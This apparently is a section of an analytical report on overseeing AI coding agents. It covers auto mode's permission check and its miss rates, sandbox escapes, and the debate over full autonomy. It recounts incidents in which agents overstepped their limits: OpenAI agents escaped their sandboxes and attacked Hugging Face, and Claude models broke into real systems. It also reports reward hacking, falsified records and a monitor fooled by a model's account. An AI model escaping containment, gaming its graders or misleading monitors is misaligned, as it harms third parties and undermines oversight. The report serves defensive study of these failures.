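An agent without the password to the order database can't delete the orders, however careless its reviewer is, and it doesn't need access to the live shop to fix the tax bug.

Narrow permissions take work to set up because someone has to decide what each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested software that makes this decision automatically. One classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did so in 11%, but it also left more risky permissions in place. When a necessary permission is missing, the task fails or the agent has to ask a person for it.

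Limits work best when software outside the agent enforces them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, in some runs with a gate that blocked destructive requests regardless of the agent's instructions. One agent tried to purge a calendar using several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times. Such behaviour was rare. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs that had neither a gate nor a written prohibition. The trial's pre-specified analysis was inconclusive, so the trial is more useful as a demonstration than as a measurement.

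Companies can also ban a few actions. Anthropic designed auto mode's check never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid recursive deletes (commands that remove a folder and everything in it), according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site. Bans don't depend on a tired reviewer's attention, but banning one command doesn't rule out other ways of getting the same result. The shop would be safer if the agent's database account couldn't delete orders at all.

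Anthropic describes sealed environments as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Sandboxes can also leak. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, another research model found a gap on September 20 in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. OpenAI then strengthened its training environment and set its strongest models to attack it. Their findings, reported in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, concerned escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to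 the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Models in training may not have finished their safety training, and OpenAI tests them harder than a shop would test a coding agent, but a sealed environment still needs testing like any other safeguard.

When an agent has to work on live systems, the shop can make its actions reversible. The database could hide a "deleted" order for 30 days before erasing it, and an email to customers could wait ten minutes before it goes out. This gives reviewers more time to notice a mistake, though they still have to notice it before the delay ends. It doesn't help if the agent leaks a password, because a leak can't be undone.

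### How auto mode makes decisions

Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, divides an agent's actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, along with commands that the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review and undo them with version control. An AI model checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip this check.

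The model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that verdict is to block, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and its second verdict replaces the first. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

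The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps instructions hidden in web pages from reaching the checking model. Separate software scans the tool results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack. Without the tool results, however, the checking model may be unable to distinguish a database name the agent looked up from one it made up.

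When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts, or ends the program if there is no user to ask.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger this return, since at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty. The limits work less well against an agent that keeps trying. If the check missed 17% of dangerous actions at random, an agent that attempted three would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, because a check that blocks one deletion is likely to block the next.

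### Auto mode's error rates

The 17% figure comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed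 about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more reassuring, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the check to them.

In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks with hidden instructions, ten times each, against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test shows little about how much the checks add.

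Auto mode did far worse when users' requests were vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, with requests that deliberately left the limits unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task permitted, partly because it doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something. If the usual command for deleting a record wasn't available, for example, the agent would often edit the file that stored the record instead. Even among the actions it did check, auto mode missed 70% of those that exceeded the task's limits.

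Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of three products. The checks missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure comes from 24 actions, of which the check missed 13. When Yang and colleagues reran the check on those actions twice, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

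| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after the changes | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, actions that reached the check | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 54% | 37% |
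| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

It is debatable whether the high miss rates are the check's fault. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. Under the benchmark's answer key, deleting anyone's files but the user's own is out of scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. A human reviewer with the same information would have been guessing too. However, Anthropic instructs its check to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a check that followed this strictly would have blocked many of these actions.

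Either way, the problem has a simple remedy. Yang and colleagues added one statement to each request, saying for example that the agent could delete only files in the test environment that belonged to Alex and to a particular project. On those 132 actions, the three products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the products also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action.

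However, Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key, so the statements covered everything that mattered. A busy programmer will leave things out, and nobody has tested how well incomplete statements work. Codex's check also approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because the likely damage was small.

### When the check has the agent's blind spots

In the test of Qwen Code, the same model served as both the agent and the check. If a vague request leads the agent to treat a colleague's files as part of its task, the check may well do the same.

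Suppose an agent misreads one request in 100 and its check misses 10% of errors. If the failures are unrelated, one request in 1,000 ends in an undetected error. If the check repeats half of the agent's misreadings, one in 200 does. To learn how often a check repeats its agents' misreadings, a company has to try it on mistakes those agents have made, as Anthropic did with its 52 actions, because a score on somebody else's test cases won't show this.

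A different checking model might help, but it can't supply missing information. Yang and colleagues had nine models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, judge the same actions under the original requests. The most accurate setup still missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of permitted ones. Replacing each product's checking model with a stronger one from the same company didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a second-stage verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

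Extra AI reviewers don't reliably solve the problem either, as Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked Claude agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. With everyone else discharged at $500 each, the average would be about $1,445.

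The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose differently from single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by a manager and eight coders than for software written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they found a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for about 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for less of the gap in a second task, which involved a news recommender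 that had to choose between popular and accurate articles.

Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. A group chat gave mixed results. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. With a lead, someone was more likely to test the complete system, and the document seems to have made the agents more cautious in general.

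These were all Claude models, working on tasks built to force a conflict, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks. A company that runs teams of agents should still give one agent responsibility for the whole result and test the team as well as its members. A lead agent that can change every file would be a valuable target for an attacker, so it should work in a sealed copy of the files. Auto mode partially safeguards handoffs by checking the task when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent's check would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's own.

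### Helping people judge better

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support the people who oversee agents. They took most from research on other kinds of automation and tested none themselves.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agreeing on a plan with the agent before it acted prevented some problematic actions but didn't help people stop the rest. Another method is batch review, in which the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents all the changes together. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants reviewed finished code in much this way and fixed only 39% of the hidden defects, but the study had no comparison group that approved each action. Batch review at least lets people see how the changes fit together, and it is a reasonable choice when they can still undo the changes.

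Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't sway them. Before opening the agent's plan for the tax bug, the programmer might write, "This should change the tax code and nothing in the database." If the plan includes a database command, the mismatch is obvious. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents. The note might take a minute to write, and it could also serve as a statement of limits, which made the automated checks far more accurate.

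Planted errors are the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic used them only to measure its testers' performance, but they might also improve it. Radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did better after seeing which defects they had missed. But a reliable measurement takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Reviewing planted requests also takes attention away from real ones.

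Breaks and rotation are easy to arrange, but they can only undo tiredness. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline among Anthropic's testers, perfect breaks would only have kept them at their early rate of 17%, which is still very low. A separate reviewer helps in a different way, because a colleague gains nothing from approving the programmer's work quickly. But the company has to pay for the colleague's time, including the time spent understanding the task.

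Some proposals would use software to monitor the reviewers, recording whether they spend less time on each request as the day goes on or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The monitoring could also fail, since a reviewer who knows that the software measures reading time can leave a request open for 30 seconds without reading it. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce the surveillance problem but hide which reviewers need help.

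Users may also dislike being slowed down. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that don't discourage them from relying too much on AI. This is a serious practical objection, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks turned off, and adding more steps could raise that share. Extra steps are more likely to stay in use if companies reserve them for a few actions whose danger is obvious to the people doing the work.

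### Stopping agents quickly

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system that can halt any research job running its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output.

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of looking them up on every request. If Control Room breaks down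 or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests, which stops legitimate research too.

A halt can only limit the damage that comes after it. An agent can do harm for as long as it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop it. In the September 20 escape, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports. If a 35-second halt had followed the acknowledgement, the model would have had less than 19 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours, and nearly all of that time would have passed before the person acknowledged the alert.

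The same is true of the online shop's 20 coding agents, which together propose 1,200 actions an hour. They would take about 12 actions in 35 seconds and 300 in 15 minutes. No halt would be quick enough to prevent a single delete command. Stopping the model's output might not stop a program the agent had already started, so the shop should also be able to cancel the agent's passwords.

Detecting misbehaviour quickly takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the monitored models use to produce their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitors pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can page staff. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before,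 and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments, which might have been more serious had it worked.

### Dividing the shop's decisions

The programmer at the shop should begin by writing down the limits of the task and giving the agent a sealed copy of the code with invented orders. The agent's actions could then be divided like this:

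| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading code, editing the tax calculation, running tests in the sealed copy | Runs |
| Other commands, such as downloading a software package | The automated check decides |
| Deleting live orders, sending customer data outside, turning off logs or backups, changing its own permissions | Blocked |
| Deploying to the live site, changing how the live database stores orders, emailing customers | A second person decides |

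The first group can run freely because mistakes there are easy to undo. Since auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, the shop should keep its live settings and data somewhere else. The agent never needs the blocked actions for its work, so banning them does little harm. Anyone who needs to delete live orders can do it themselves.

That leaves few decisions for people. Anthropic found that 0.8% of agents' tool calls looked irreversible, and at that rate the 20 agents would produce about ten such actions an hour. Reviewing them would take less than six minutes at 33 seconds each, the time volunteers took when a prompt spelled out the consequences. The reviewer could spend several times as long on each and still check a sample of what the automated check approved. The best share of actions to escalate depends on how quickly reviewers tire, as in Turan's model, so the shop should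 plant a few errors and adjust the reviewer's load according to how many are caught.

Outside working hours, deployments should wait until morning. A monitor should be able to cancel the agents' passwords without waiting for a person, because an alert at four in the morning may go unread for hours.

A wrong tax rate in the shop's own test could still get past all of this, because the test would pass and the deployment request would look routine. The reviewer should work out the tax on an order or two by hand before approving the request, and the shop should keep the old version ready to restore.

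## What is the case against building fully autonomous agents?

The online shop can divide its decisions like this only because its riskiest actions still wait for a person. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should never give up that kind of control completely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the more risk they face.
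2. Safety failures spread into other kinds of harm. If an attacker hijacks an agent and makes it send out private files, the attacker can use them to damage the owner's reputation, take the owner's money and pick new victims. People who trust the agent too much make this worse.
3. An agent that is free to write and run any code could override human control.
4. An agent that people still partly control offers a better balance of benefit and risk.
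5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

### From rising risk to a ban

Mitchell and colleagues based the first premise on a review of claims about agents in research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news stories. They sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, then considered what would happen to each value as an agent moved up their five-level scale. For nine values, including privacy, safety and security, they concluded that risk rises with autonomy. For the other five, including efficiency, they expected both risk and benefit to rise.

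A review of this kind can show what sorts of harm to expect and how they might come about, such as when an agent takes several steps that each look safe but do damage together. The review can't show how often such harms happen, because Mitchell and colleagues didn't compare failure rates at different levels of autonomy. Some of their ratings are also debatable. For instance, they mark the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explain only that those risks exist at every level.

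The premise is still broadly right, because an agent that never stops to ask can make every mistake a supervised one can, plus those a supervisor would have caught. The main exception is an agent that asks about everything, which can tire its reviewer and end up less safe than one that asks less.

Rising risk can't justify the ban by itself, though. It would also rule out the partly autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues accept, since those are riskier than a chatbot. They need to show that the last step up the scale adds more risk than benefit:

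R(full) − R(partial) > B(full) − B(partial)

Here R is the expected harm at each level and B is the expected benefit. Mitchell and colleagues write that they found "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents. But they also say that agents become more helpful at every level, and that greater autonomy might even produce new ways of tackling environmental problems. Perhaps they mean that a partly autonomous agent could do nearly as much good. That is probably true for the shop, where a second person needs only a few minutes an hour to review the riskiest actions. It may not be true everywhere, and they didn't measure either side of the comparison.

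The most vivid example that opponents of fully autonomous agents give for keeping people in control is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a rare decision with catastrophic stakes. But the people who found the mistake had only one alarm to judge and could check it against separate evidence, which is usually not true of a programmer facing the sixtieth approval prompt of the day.

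### Code-writing agents are already ordinary products

A ban based on Mitchell and colleagues' table would cover ordinary products such as Claude Code and Codex, because they write and run new code. Their text uses the narrower wording "beyond predefined constraints", but whether that avoids the problem depends on what counts as going beyond a constraint.

A ban on fully autonomous agents would prohibit almost nothing if it covered only agents with no constraints at all, because even a carelessly deployed agent runs under a user account with limited permissions. A ban on agents that could get past the constraints people have set would address a real danger, but developers can't tell from the design alone whether they have built such an agent. They have to find out whether the constraints hold. In July 2026, OpenAI started a large test of agents in sealed environments, which made them nominally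 only semi-autonomous. By the next day, some of them had reached the public internet.

With the added words, the argument works, but its conclusion changes from banning a kind of product to requiring developers to show that an agent can't escape its limits before they let it run. This is easier to defend, and it fits Mitchell and colleagues' own call for ways to verify that agents can't override the constraints people set. It would allow an ordinary coding agent as long as its sandbox and permissions hold.

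### Agents that pursue the wrong goals

Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments against AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Several, such as the one about social bias, apply to almost any AI system. The most distinctive arguments are about an agent's goals and whether people would notice if those goals went wrong.

An agent that can replace its objective might choose one that harms people. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models, strongly prompted to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. Training can also produce bad behaviour without any change of objective. Developers often train models by rewarding high scores, and a model may learn to score well without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. If deceiving the grader raises the score, the training itself does not discourage it.

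A reviewer who reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works may still miss this, because models sometimes leave out considerations that influenced their answers. Agents may also coordinate with one another to complete their own tasks at other people's expense.

Some of the other arguments are much weaker. Adewumi and colleagues note that the number of AI incidents reported in the media stayed below 100 for about seven years, then climbed past 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had launched a few months earlier, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The count doesn't show that each system became more dangerous, let alone that autonomy was the cause. Adewumi and colleagues also argue that keeping people as overseers would protect jobs and give workers time to learn new skills. But Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills while watching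 machines, which suggests that overseeing AI could erode workers' skills instead.

More fundamentally, Adewumi and colleagues don't consistently treat self-chosen goals as the source of danger. They write that autonomous weapons without responsible oversight would be an existential threat even if the weapons only adapted to their surroundings. If so, the lack of oversight matters more than who chose the objective. Yet they leave developers to decide what responsible oversight means in each field. They reject companies' safety procedures as a complete answer because these don't guarantee safety, but the experiments with reviewers show that human oversight doesn't guarantee it either.

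### AI that predicts instead of acting

Another way to avoid the problem is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals to pursue in it.

The case against fully autonomous agents starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. People can't list every behaviour they would find unacceptable, so a capable agent may satisfy the wording of its instructions in a way nobody intended. Even if the goal is worded perfectly, the agent may learn a slightly different one that happens to produce the right behaviour in training. Many goals, including harmless ones, are also easier to achieve if the agent has more resources and isn't switched off, so it may seek power or try to preserve itself.

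Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle, which says that people should carefully evaluate an extremely severe risk of unknown likelihood before taking it. They don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. The principle fills a gap in Mitchell and colleagues' argument. If the worst outcome of full autonomy could be human extinction, a developer shouldn't wait for measured failure rates before taking precautions. The principle is a much weaker argument against a coding agent in a sealed copy of an online shop, where the worst outcome is some wasted work.

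Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each is. The other would use those theories to answer questions, again with probabilities. Its designers would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on the effects of its answers in the real world. They could also have it make predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist. Without such measures, a system that forecasts elections might learn to make forecasts that come true because they influence the result.

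Scientists could use such a system to form hypotheses and plan experiments. It could also act as a check on agents. Before the shop's agent ran a command, the system would estimate the probability that the command would do harm, and other software would block it if the estimate was above a set limit:

allow the action only if P(harm | action, situation) < limit

This check wouldn't get tired as a person would. But the limit would have to account for how many actions the agents take. If the shop's 20 agents together took 1,200 actions an hour, and each action carried a risk of harm just under one in a thousand, the shop should expect about one harmful action an hour.

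Scientist AI is a research plan, and its safety depends partly on how people use it. A programmer could ask the system which of a hundred commands was most likely to achieve some goal, have a simple program run that command, and repeat. The combination would be an agent, even though the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that society may build powerful agents anyway, and offer the check as a way to reduce the danger.

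### Limiting agents to what people can oversee

A simpler argument rests on the limits of human reviewers and needs no theory about how AI develops goals. An agent that could do serious, irreversible harm is safe to use only if someone can catch and stop its dangerous actions. People can carefully judge only a limited number of actions, and agents already take far more. So agents should have only as much autonomy as people can oversee.

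This sets a limit that a company can calculate. If each of m reviewers can carefully judge μ actions an hour, and each agent produces n actions an hour that need review, the number of agents should be no more than

N = mμ / n

Volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues took 33 seconds per decision with the clearest prompts. At that rate, one reviewer can judge about 109 actions an hour. If an agent takes 60 actions an hour and all of them need review, that reviewer can't oversee two agents. If only the 0.8% that look irreversible need review, the same person could oversee about 227 agents. Most of the argument is therefore about which actions need review and whether software can identify them reliably.

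A reviewer with enough time can still miss the danger, so a company should run fewer agents than this if its reviewers miss too many planted errors.

The argument also depends on whether automated checks count as oversight. If only human review counts, the companies building the most advanced models are already far over the limit, since their staff read perhaps one agent transcript in a million. If tested automated checks count too, the limit is much higher and will rise as the checks improve. Excluding them would be arbitrary, because Anthropic's check caught far more planted commands than its human testers did. If they are included, the argument supports a movable limit on autonomy rather than a permanent ban.

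The argument's weakest point is its assumption that safety requires oversight. A sealed environment could keep an unsupervised agent from doing harm. Two sets of incidents in 2026 tested whether sealing works.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed environment. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote their 2025 paper. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

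Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found a way to work out the answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so they could have simply submitted the answers. The agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task.

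OpenAI had some oversight. It restricted the agents' network access, and a security tool could alert on-call staff. But to measure the models' full abilities, it had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had also focused on internal coding work rather than on tests like this one.

People saw warning signs well before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced a June 27 alert from the security tool to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the software store, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw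 the agents had used, and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20, nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

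Nobody could have approved these agents' actions one at a time. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining.

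A person who had to approve only unusual steps would have had a better chance. An agent shared Hugging Face users' credentials that it had found online about 19 hours before the first theft of data from the company's servers, which left plenty of time to refuse a request. But an approval prompt works only if the agent has to go through it, and these agents had escaped by a route that had no prompt. The agents might also have misled the reviewer. One proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, although METR found that when the agents tried to falsify their records, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

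The June 27 alert is the most important evidence about human oversight, because people could have stopped the agents but let them continue. A larger team might have made the same decision. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI made that estimate knowing what to look for, and METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards.

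### Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and announced them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

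In all four incidents, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner that built the test environment had misconfigured it and left it connected. In each run, one model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention or the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts in its products. Nobody at Anthropic noticed while the models were working. One incident happened in January and came to light only in August.

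A human approver would plausibly have helped most with Claude Opus 4.7. The model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. Someone who knew the limits of the exercise could have corrected the mistake in a sentence. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

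Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It published a malicious package in the public store from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic found that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It might have persuaded a reviewer, especially one who shared the testers' mistaken belief that the environment was offline. One of Anthropic's newer automated monitors missed the incident because it accepted the model's account. A reviewer who checked the network connection instead would probably have stopped the run.

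The third model, an internal research model, broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued in most of Anthropic's replays.

All four incidents came from seven runs, which a small team could have watched if it had known which seven to pick out of more than 141,000. Automated checks could have helped with that. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and auto mode's check would have blocked two of them.

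### Were these only failures of containment?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks the main lesson is an old one. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he describes OpenAI's case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, the sandboxes failed to contain the AI and engineers should fix them, but we can conclude little about autonomy from the case.

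The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do something similar. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Both companies had also removed safeguards that their customers get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding agent cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

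A routine check could have found the internet connection in Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, days after staff had fixed an earlier one. If more capable agents are better at finding such flaws, developers can't assume that a sandbox, once built, will keep containing the agents inside it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident that failed containment can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Many commercial agents need similar access to be useful. The shop's agent can fix the tax bug in a sealed environment, but an agent that orders stock has to deal with real suppliers.

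In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly. When it simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training seems to help, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the models to avoid such actions.

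The harm in these cases required both a leaky environment and agents that nobody could stop in time. Fixing either problem would probably have prevented the harm, so the agents' autonomy was partly to blame, along with the poor containment.

The incidents also support some arguments against full autonomy more than others. None of these agents seems to have chosen a new final objective. They were trying to pass tests that people had set, so a ban on AI that develops its own objectives wouldn't obviously have covered them. The incidents fit much better with the warnings about reward hacking and with Bengio and colleagues' claim that a harmless goal can lead to dangerous steps. There was less sign of self-preservation. Some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

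If an agent's autonomy should match how well people can oversee it, both companies could still have run their tests, since developers need to know what their models can do. But OpenAI should have had working monitors before it launched tens of thousands of agents, and should have stopped the run on June 27. Anthropic should have had someone confirm that the environment was offline before leaving a model alone in it for up to 34 hours.

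## What is the case for allowing fully autonomous agents?

Most arguments for more autonomy come from companies that want agents to work without constant approval, and from researchers who think a ban would do little good or some harm. Hardly anyone argues that agents should be impossible to stop. But people can stretch these arguments to defend agents beyond anyone's control, so it matters how much autonomy each one supports.

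### Human approval is a poor baseline

Anthropic argues, using evidence from Claude Code, that automated checks are safer than the human approvals they replace. In its experiment, the check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers refused. For programmers who are tired of approval prompts, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to turn off every check.

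Anthropic adds that the check blocks something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. False alarms alone could explain that figure, so it doesn't clearly show that the check is useful, as Anthropic suggests. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic measured in its own staff's work, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁵) of at least one block. Anthropic's two examples of what the check blocked are more persuasive. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

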